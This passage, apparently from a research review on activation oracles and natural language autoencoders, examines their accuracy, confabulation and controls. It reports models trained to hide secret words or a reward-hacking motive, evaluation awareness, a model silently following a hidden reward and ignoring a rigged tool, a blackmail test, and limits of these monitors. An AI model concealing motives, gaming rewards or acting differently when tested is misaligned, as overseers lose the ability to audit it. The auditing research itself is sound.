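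The linear probe was no better than the LatentQA decoder. Li and colleagues think the probe more likely found its answers in the activations than supplied them itself. But a probe can also learn to favor common options, and with 40 test subjects, an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about seven percentage points. If the activations contained little about the attributes, the accuracies in both rows of the table would be near chance, and removing the target model's knowledge could not have lowered them.

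All of these experiments used models with about eight billion parameters, a limitation that Li and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of size is hard to predict, because a larger verbalizer might read activations better but would also store more knowledge, which would improve its guesses. In Chen and colleagues' TextWorld test, smaller models scored lower mainly because they failed to follow instructions. The seven-billion-parameter model gave neither of the two permitted answers 27% of the time, compared with 4% for the largest model. When the models gave a permitted answer, accuracy was similar at all sizes.

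Li and colleagues propose a test that avoids invented words and names. It uses inputs to which the target model and the verbalizer give different answers, for instance because one has more recent training data. If the verbalizer switches to the target model's answer when it receives the activations, recovering the input text can't explain the change, since the verbalizer would have given its own answer if it had only the text.

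## Activation oracles and the same-text test, December 2025 to September 2026

Li and colleagues had tested a decoder trained on one type of question, which left open whether better training could produce a verbalizer that reports information stored in the target model. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained verbalizers on much more varied data, and these found some of the secrets that other models had learned in training. In March 2026, researchers ran a harder test on ordinary reasoning. They changed the problem a model was working on but kept the tokens at the reading point the same, and the verbalizer's answer hardly ever changed.

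### A million training examples

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target model and learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 ask about the target model's system prompt and come from Pan and colleagues' data.
- 336,000 ask a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- 600,000 ask for the words just before or after the tokens whose activations the oracle received.

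Predicting neighboring words needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many of these examples as they like. Adding them improved most of the test scores.

The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation to the vector at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's vector, v is the target model's activation, and ‖ ‖ is vector length. The activation keeps its direction but is rescaled to the length of h. Pan and colleagues had replaced h, but when the oracle researchers tried this after the second layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000 times longer during training. Without the added term, the oracle is just a language model with a question in its prompt, so a no-signal baseline is easy to run.

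### Secrets in the weights

The most convincing result comes from a guessing game called Taboo. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each to give hints about a different secret word without writing it. The oracle received activations from prompts that demanded the word, along with the question "What is the secret word in this text?", and named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

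Neither the prior nor text inversion can explain this score. Without activations, the input would be the same for all 20 copies, so the oracle could be right at most 5% of the time. The copies also received the same prompts, so recovering the prompt would not help the oracle tell them apart.

The other tests of secrets are less clear. Some models had learned to answer as if the user were a man, or a woman, and the oracle identified the gender 97% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. Another model followed hidden instructions written in its prompt in base64, a standard text encoding. The oracle recovered these 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that used internals. But anyone who knows base64 can decode such a prompt, so this test doesn't exclude text inversion. Anthropic's summary of the work notes that prompting the target model worked better on this task.

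The researchers also built their own version of Li and colleagues' dataset of invented people with shuffled attributes. Oracles for the three open models correctly named about 14% of the attributes, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but oracles with less varied training did about as well. The target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about these people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so the facts may not have been available in the activations in any general form.

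Even the Taboo result may not carry over to models that nobody fine-tuned for a test. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a strong, constant trace in a model's activations, which may be much easier to read than content that is present only briefly. The builders of the Taboo models tried to weaken this trace by mixing in 90% ordinary chat data. In a later experiment by Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues (2026), none of the oracles could recover a Taboo word from prompts unrelated to the game, which suggests that a constant trace is not the whole explanation.

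### The same tokens with a different problem behind them

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the published oracles for Qwen3, mostly on the model's step-by-step reasoning. They noted that oracles are trained mostly to recover nearby words, so they looked for tasks where that would not help.

For one of these tasks, they wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. The complete version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, while the incomplete version gives only its floor area. They took 54 passages from Qwen's reasoning that don't reveal whether anything is missing, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model lacked information.

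| Problem given to Qwen | Tokens at the reading point | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own, from the complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own, from the incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete problem | 57% |

With identical tokens, the oracle gave the same verdict on the complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and every report of missing information on a complete problem was a confabulation. Changing the tokens while keeping the problem incomplete had a much larger effect: the share of positive answers fell from 78% to 57%. The oracle's verdict therefore depended far more on the words at the reading point than on whether the problem was complete.

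This is strong evidence that the oracle's answers to this question were useless, but weaker evidence that it can't read the activations. Perhaps the activations at such neutral words contain little information about the missing fact. In a blog post on a later project, *Building better activation oracles*, the researchers say the task may be impossible for an oracle. A probe that distinguished the complete from the incomplete cases using the same activations would have ruled out that explanation. A yes-or-no verdict can also hide a change in probability, as with "door" and "drawer", where a decoder used the scan but always wrote the same sentence.

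Another task used about 200 questions on which Qwen changed its answer to match a preference the user had expressed, without mentioning the preference in its reasoning. The oracle had to tell which answers the user had influenced on 20 prompts, half with the preference and half without. Its AUC was 0.60 when it was given Qwen's full response. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. With ten prompts of each kind, the standard error is about 0.13, so the result doesn't show whether the oracle did better than chance.

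*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83 for the original oracle on a similar task. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question, and accuracy doesn't reflect how the probability of "No" varied between questions. Bauer and colleagues think this bias largely explains Jakkli and colleagues' poor results. The bias could explain the AUC of 0.60 only if that AUC was calculated from the written answers rather than their probabilities.

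The clearest confabulations came from arithmetic. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what number Qwen was about to write, and it kept producing "the number 10" or "value of 12", whether the correct number was 138 or −8,369. They did not check whether the correct number was among the oracle's next most probable answers.

### Editing the reasoning before the reading point

Jakkli and colleagues also studied backtracking, where a model stops and reconsiders. They took cases in which the oracle had correctly said why Qwen backtracked, then edited the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would backtrack for a different reason. The tokens at the reading point stayed the same. Many edits failed because Qwen no longer backtracked or did so for some unrelated reason, which left 15 usable cases:

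- In eight, the oracle changed its answer to the new reason.
- In five, it gave the same answer as before.
- In two, it changed its answer but got the new reason wrong.

In one successful case, Qwen was checking that 17 × 23 is 391. In the original text, it used an algebraic identity, and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited text, Qwen checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer described the model as uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit". But just before the reading point, the edited text described the check as covering only the units digit. All eight successful answers restated a word from the text immediately before the reading point.

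Only the activations changed in the oracle's input in these eight cases, so the oracle must have used them, but it didn't necessarily read Qwen's reasons for backtracking. Activations carry traces of earlier words, so an oracle can pass this version of the same-text control by text inversion. Excluding text inversion completely requires keeping the whole text the same while changing something about the model, such as its weights, as in the Taboo game.

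### Vague answers and answers without activations

An oracle can avoid obvious mistakes by giving vague answers. Jakkli and colleagues probed Qwen's reasoning at 77 points in 33 problems from mathematics, physics and logic, and a language model judged 49.4% of the oracle's answers vague or generic. In one typical answer, the oracle said the model was uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation, which would fit almost any arithmetic problem. Its specific answers were sometimes far off. For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it said the model was considering "the number of eggs laid by the first and second hens".

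To find out how often the oracle gave a useful explanation, the researchers collected 2,300 points where Qwen backtracked or changed its approach and the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. The researchers then removed those that another language model could work out from the preceding text, which left about 100, or roughly 5% of all the answers.

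That 5% is the share of answers that text inversion probably can't explain, not an estimate of how often the oracle reads activations. The filter may have removed answers that the oracle read from the model's activations but that were also predictable from the text. Some of the remaining answers may be lucky guesses, since the researchers asked three questions at each point and tried three choices of tokens. Luck probably played a small part, though, because a language model given only the tokens at the reading point got none of 181 cases right. It got 51 right when it also received the user's prompt.

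Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether Qwen was censoring its answers on three political topics, both with activations and, as a no-signal baseline, without them. The oracle detected the censorship in five of nine runs with activations and seven of nine without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the transcript succeeded in five. Nine runs are too few to show that activations made the answers worse, but they give no sign that activations helped. The oracle shares Qwen's knowledge of these topics, and a question that mentions the topic can be enough to prompt the right answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a workshop version of the work, recommends a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion as standard checks.

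### Where the oracle did better than a reader of the text

On some other tasks, the oracle did better than a language model that saw only the words at the reading point. The gap was largest for recovering the preceding words. There, the oracle scored 45% on F1, a measure of overlap that penalizes both missing and extra words, while the language model scored 19.5%. For the words that came next, the oracle scored 38% and the language model scored 29.8%.

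Both are tasks from the oracle's training, applied to reasoning text instead of web pages and ordinary chats. The results show that the oracle had learned to use activations and could still do so on a new kind of text. Recovering the previous words is text inversion by definition, so the larger gap on that task provides little evidence about whether an oracle can report anything else. Predicting the next words comes closer to reading what the model is about to do.

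Jakkli and colleagues also turned backtracking into a multiple-choice test with four options per question. In one question, Qwen had found two conflicting results, 168 and 840, and the oracle correctly chose the option that Qwen was uncertain between them. The oracle scored 66%, and a language model given only words such as "Wait" scored 47%, a difference of about three answers on the 15 questions. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the language model's result suggests that some answers could be guessed from the options. Still, the oracle did much better here than when it had to explain the backtracking in its own words.

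The most interesting positive result comes from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Jakkli and colleagues used a vector that makes Qwen talk like a pirate. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen began to write "Ahoy, matey!" At 0.15, its reply was nearly the same as usual, and a language model that read it detected no change, but the oracle described Qwen as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea" and behaving in a cheerful, mischievous and unusual way.

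The text contained almost no clues to the concept, so the oracle must have picked up the added vector. However, the researchers tried only one concept, and the vector may have steered the oracle's answer without the oracle reading it. An oracle receives activations by adding them to its own, which is also how steering works, so a vector that makes Qwen talk about the sea could do the same to an oracle made from Qwen. Giving the same activations to a copy of Qwen without the oracle training would show how much of the effect depends on that training.

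### Training on questions that the nearby text does not answer

Bauer and colleagues tried to correct the training data. They thought Pan and colleagues' questions encouraged guessing, because the activations often did not contain the answers. To create new questions, they had a language model split the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly available in its activations. The oracle received activations from the first part only.

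Bauer and colleagues also trained on text that the target model had written itself, took activations from five neighboring layers instead of one, and added them at twice the strength. They built AObench, a set of 11 tests that includes several of Jakkli and colleagues' tasks. The overall score, where zero is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A combined measure of avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and a measure of answer specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. They describe the gains in capability as marginal and say that the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

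One AObench test gives the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ in meaning. The new oracle did much better on this test. But an oracle that recovers earlier words would also pass, as the units-digit case shows. The answers can also differ without being true.

The original oracle also did better with more activations. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation, 1.94 with 20 and 2.10 with 50. Jakkli and colleagues had given it only a few, so their backtracking results may underestimate what it can do. With 20 activations, it roughly matched Qwen3-8B answering the same question from the full text, and with 50 it did better. Since more activations also reveal more of the text, the higher scores could come from better text inversion.

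A fairer baseline would have the same training as the oracle but receive the preceding text instead of the activations. Bauer and colleagues trained such a model early in the project and found that it performed about as well as the oracle, though they do not consider the result strong evidence. The result would make sense because the baseline is a copy of the target model and can compute the same activations from the text. If it holds, an oracle would add little for someone who monitors a model and already has the transcript. An oracle could still help to locate information in a particular activation or to audit a model whose weights differ from the baseline's.

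In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead build a verbalizer on the two-step procedure that Li and colleagues had used as a test. Here, one model reconstructs the input from a single activation, and another answers from the reconstruction. A user can therefore check whether a mistake was already in the reconstruction. To improve the first model, the researchers sampled eight reconstructions at a time and trained it to prefer those that preserved the main idea, details, names and numbers.

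On short texts processed by Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.59 on questions about the main idea and 0.62 on questions about details. An activation oracle scored 0.38 and 0.47 on the same texts. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the same language model supplied the training rewards and graded the test. The reconstructions also became repetitive, and in 28% of them at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats. The method reduces false claims about the input, but it is still text inversion.

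### Oracles that leave out what they can read

In the original Taboo tests, the oracle was trained on the model before the model was taught a secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle does worse when it is trained on the suspect model itself, though an auditor might expect it to do better. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and compared three kinds of oracle. The table shows how often each kind named the word when the target model had been trained only to give hints, without ordinary chat data.

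| Model whose activations the oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The original Qwen, with no secret | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The differences were smaller for target models that had also learned to refuse requests for the word, and all the oracles did worse on these models. The failure depended on the word rather than the model. When one target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

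The missing word was still present inside the oracle. A linear probe on the oracle's activations near its last layers identified the word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Bersia and Gaintseva caution that a similar probe on the target models may partly have detected which fine-tuned copy the activations came from. But another experiment also suggests that training changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer. When they removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's middle layers, especially layers 18 to 23, the probability of the secret word rose again.

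Fornasiere and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot independently. They used small OLMo models with a fondness for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. An oracle trained on an Italian-food model was worse at detecting that preference in related models but could still detect the submarine fixation, and the reverse held for the submarine oracle. Their tentative explanation divides an activation into three parts:

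activation = m + q + d

Here m is common to all the model's activations, q comes from the trained-in behavior, and d depends on the current text. The training questions are about the text, so the correct answers depend on d and not on m. An oracle learns to ignore whatever does not help it answer, including q if q is present throughout training. If the oracle trains on the original model instead, q first appears in the audit and stands out as new.

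In the Taboo game, an oracle built from a secret-keeping model might also inherit that model's tendency to avoid writing the word. This explanation fits the food and submarine models less well because they expressed their preferences openly.

This makes the original successes harder to apply in practice. Developers often have a copy of a model from before a particular round of fine-tuning, but when a behavior emerges gradually during pretraining, there may be no earlier version without it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that researchers also report how an oracle performs when it is trained on the model under study. They tested models that fully expressed the unwanted behavior, so the effect may be weaker when a behavior is faint.

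### What a confidence score can and cannot replace

Oracles are not trained to express doubt, so a confabulation reads much like a correct answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to attach a confidence score to an oracle's answer. It tested four oracles from the Qwen and Gemma families on the Taboo game, with 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method.

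The table gives the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better. The AUC here is for separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes when asked | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability it gives to the label "very high" | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
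| The probability of its answer | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| The probability of its choice from a list of the 20 words | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The number the oracle writes is useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Choosing from a list worked best and also raised accuracy, from 22–43% with free answers to 53–65%. Wrong free answers were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password". Even when none of 20 free answers contained the secret word, the oracle chose it from the list about a quarter of the time. A wrong free answer is therefore poor evidence that the oracle had not detected the word.

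Agreement between samples is useful when there is no list. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each Taboo case and kept only cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19% of cases but raised accuracy from 47% to 94%. An auditor with many answers and little time could use such a filter to choose which to investigate first.

A confidence score can't replace a no-signal baseline. In the scanner example, a decoder that ignores the scan and always gives "door" a probability of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, because "door" is right 90% of the time. Agreement has the same weakness, since an oracle that answers "the number 10" to every arithmetic problem is perfectly consistent. Confidence is evidence of reading in the Taboo game only because the prior can score no more than 5% and the prompt doesn't contain the word. Without these safeguards, an oracle could be just as confident and well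 calibrated when it answers from the recovered text.

Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles often remained confident when they gave the wrong word, so a confidence threshold would not have revealed this blind spot. The best scores also require knowledge that an auditor may lack. Choosing from a list works only if the right answer is on it, and tuning the agreement score to a particular oracle required about five secret words that the researchers already knew. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has neither such a list nor known examples, and can use confidence to rank the answers but not to estimate how many are true.

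## Natural language autoencoders and their authors' own checks, May 2026

Researchers train activation oracles on questions with known answers, but nobody knows the correct description of an arbitrary activation. A natural language autoencoder avoids this problem by scoring each description on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026, after using it in safety tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023.

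### Training descriptions to rebuild activations

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed form is English text. The verbalizer, which writes this text, is a copy of the target model. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from, which reads the description and outputs a vector. Training has three steps:

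1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor turns each description back into a vector.
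3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that give a small reconstruction error. The reconstructor also learns to reduce its error on those descriptions.

Step 1 is called the warm start. Some early runs without it produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved, because the reconstruction score doesn't measure readability. A further penalty during step 3 keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start.

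The warm start also affects what the descriptions claim. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, but it was told to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating guesses about a model's thoughts that were based on the text alone. Reinforcement learning can correct these guesses only where a correction improves the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

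### Fraction of variance explained

The team measured reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

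This score has a useful property that BLEU and similar measures lack. If the verbalizer ignored the activation, its text would be statistically independent of h, and so would the reconstruction. The error would then be

average of ‖h − ĥ‖² = average of ‖h − h̄‖² + average of ‖h̄ − ĥ‖²

which is at least as large as the error from guessing the average. The FVE could not be above zero, however fluent or plausible the text. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 therefore shows that the descriptions as a whole depend on the activations, without a separate no-signal baseline. It does not show that any particular claim does.

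The score also can't rule out text inversion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted the input word for word. They note that the verbalizer can't copy the whole input, because descriptions are limited to under 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But a good score may not require the whole input. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of each text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an autoencoder whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 positions.

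### Editing descriptions to change behavior

To test whether the descriptions corresponded to anything the model used, the team edited them and checked whether the model's behavior changed to match. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

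h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

R is the reconstructor and α sets the strength of the change.

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the edited version to steer the model. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

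The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn a change in wording into a vector that affects the model in a related way. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". They also tried replacing the activation entirely with the reconstruction of the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

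Their next experiment addressed the worry about promoting a single word. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and it still always answered with a number.

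The edit did not change the words "odd" and "even", so it can't have worked just by making one of them more likely. The random vector control rules out the possibility that just any disturbance at that token would have the same effect. A stricter control would use a vector from an unrelated edit, such as "rabbit" to "mouse". The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt and did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

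The team took the result as evidence that the description captured the model's "latent belief" about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the vector acts like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The vector could be changing a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs.

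Both experiments also test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. The vector Δ depends only on the two descriptions, so a person who read the couplet and guessed that "rabbit" was coming could write a description by hand, edit it, and perhaps get an equally effective vector. Comparing the two vectors would show whether the verbalizer's description contributed anything beyond such a guess. The technique may be useful for steering either way, and *VERS* (2026) uses it to steer a reasoning model.

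Testing the verbalizer requires changing the activation and checking the description. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with vectors composed from the activations of words in an analogy. For some analogies, the verbalizer never mentioned the word that completes the analogy when given the activation of the third word alone, but it mentioned that word in 77% to 82% of descriptions when given the composed vector.

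### Evidence from outside the autoencoder

Some of the team's case studies had independent support. When Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it. Across five transcripts with five different languages, mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer wasn't mentioning foreign languages indiscriminately. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated response, and they later found such examples. This shows that the descriptions helped them form a hypothesis, though the foreign-language replies alone might have suggested the same one.

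In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features contribute to an output and don't use the verbalizer, supported this explanation.

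### Three manipulations of evaluation awareness

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually detect it only when the model writes about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoder to look for awareness that Opus 4.6 did not express. The autoencoder described activations at 50 random tokens from the responses in each transcript, and a language model graded the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description indicated it.

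Since nobody can observe what the model believes, they made three changes that should raise or lower its awareness and checked whether the measurements followed:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the measure flagged 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.
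- They added or subtracted a steering vector, computed from the difference between a prompt that mentioned testing and a similar prompt that did not. Adding the vector increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within noise.

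The comparison with real use shows that the verbalizer doesn't mention tests equally often whatever activation it receives. But the texts differ too, so text inversion could produce the same result. One description counted as showing test awareness referred to "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a well-known set of difficult science questions). The verbalizer itself might have recognized the benchmark after recovering the question's style from the activation. The realism edits keep the underlying task the same, so its subject or difficulty can't explain the result, but they still change the text.

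Steering comes closest to a same-text control because the prompt stays the same, even if the responses change. The increase after adding the vector is weak evidence, since the researchers had put something about testing into the activations the verbalizer received. The fall after subtracting the vector is more informative because it suggests that the original descriptions depended on something already in the activations, although subtracting a vector can also introduce new content.

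Šekrst and Geld argue that none of these manipulations shows that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that represents how artificial a prompt looks, or whether the prompt is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way.

An input-only baseline would give a model the transcript and ask whether it came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the answers might track awareness as well. They prefer the autoencoder because a model with the whole transcript could piece together clues that it had not combined while writing its response. They speculate that a verbalizer is less able to do this from a single activation. That seems plausible for clues scattered across a long transcript but less so for the style of a question, since even Li and colleagues' poor reconstructions from single activations preserved the kind of sentence.

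The percentages themselves are hard to interpret. If each description independently had a probability f of being graded as aware, the probability of flagging a transcript would be

1 − (1 − f)^50

An f of 0.6% would flag 26% of transcripts. The team therefore recommends using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

The measure can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the autoencoder detected them. One reason is that only 50 tokens were sampled from a response thousands of tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it, so descriptions that don't mention suspicion are poor evidence that a model is unaware.

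### False claims about the input

To study confabulation, the team ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in its descriptions against the input. Claims about broad themes were correct more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. For a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source the text did not mention. Most false claims, like this one, were related to the text's subject.

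We would expect this pattern if the activation gives the general subject and the prior fills in typical details, much as diffusion models did for brain scans. But themes are also easier to get right by chance, because "a historical text" is true of many more inputs than a specific title is. A shuffled-signal control, which checks each description against a different text, would show how much of themes' advantage comes from the activations.

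True claims also tended to recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The team uses recurrence as a sign of reliability, which makes sense because neighboring activations share most of their context. But mistakes that come from the prior can recur too, as the activation oracle's "the number 10" did.

The researchers then deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The differences were too noisy to identify which claims in a single description were false. Šekrst and Geld point out that this ordering is consistent with a reconstructor that responds to how close a claim is to the activation, since true claims are usually the closest.

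The rate of false claims stayed about the same as training continued and the FVE rose. If true claims help reconstruction more, training might have been expected to replace false claims with true ones. This may not have happened because a related false claim still helps reconstruction, so training does little to remove it.

Bazzani and Mossing later reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy, as judged by another model, during a short final stage of training. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. An evaluation that reports the share of claims that are true therefore also needs to report how specific the claims are.

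### Tests for a hidden code

The verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so they could develop a code in which certain phrases or the order of the paragraphs carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result for a publicly released autoencoder. When a model that had not been trained with the pair reworded the descriptions, the loss was only 2.1% of the distance to a description of another activation.

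These tests make a code based on exact wording or order unlikely, but a code based on the claims themselves would survive translation. For example, the imaginary verbalizer that writes "a text about sailing" for every recipe would still pass if its descriptions were translated into French.

Two other rewrites lowered the FVE substantially, one by shortening the description to two or three sentences and the other by removing contradictory claims to make it coherent. The team attributes the drops to lost information rather than a disrupted code. That is reasonable, but the coherence result also suggests that the contradictory claims helped the reconstructor, even though they couldn't all be true.

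### The auditing game and the verbalizer's own knowledge

The team's most practical test was an auditing game, in which an AI agent investigates a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the invented paper, reward models score such recipes higher.

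To win, the agent had to discover that the target had learned that its odd behavior exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without the autoencoder, even when they had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder helped agents connect the behaviors to their common cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of individual biases they found.

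Some descriptions even named the invented Oxford study. The verbalizer may have read this detail in the target's activations or supplied it from its own weights. An ordinary language model could not guess it, and the documents were not in the autoencoder's training data. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had initialized the verbalizer as a copy of the model under audit, and they note that its initial weights therefore had implicit knowledge of the documents. Li and colleagues had shown the same ambiguity when their verbalizers scored just as well on a target model that had no knowledge of the invented people.

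The table shows how different combinations of verbalizer and activations would help separate the two sources. For the first two rows, both models should process the same transcript.

| Verbalizer started as a copy of | Activations come from | What it means if the description names the secret |
|---|---|---|
| The audited model | The audited model | The secret may come from the activations or the verbalizer's weights |
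| The audited model | An unmodified Haiku 3.5, or no activations | The verbalizer's weights can supply the secret |
| An unmodified Haiku 3.5 | The audited model | The activations supplied the secret |

The main text reports only the combination in the first row. The comparisons looked feasible because the team mentions that autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully.

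One result is partial evidence that the weights alone were not enough. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but did not mention reward models. If they also started as copies of the audited model, they had the same knowledge in their weights. This result cannot replace the missing control, because changing the layer also changes what the verbalizer learns during training.

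The agents' higher win rate remains valid whichever source was responsible, because extracting a concealed motive from a copy of the model is useful in an audit. The source matters when interpreting a description at a particular token. If the reference to reward models came from the verbalizer's weights, the description would not show that the target was representing reward models as it wrote a recipe.

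*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* later used the combination in the table's last row, though with a simpler secret: each copy of a model hid a different word. The verbalizers had been trained only on the unmodified models, so their weights held no information about which word each copy was hiding. Where the copies' text was identical, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

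## Whether a good reconstruction shows that a description is true, July to October 2026

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims in their autoencoder's descriptions did not become rarer as its reconstructions improved. Between July and October 2026, several researchers examined how a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about the text. Most of their evidence comes from autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B.

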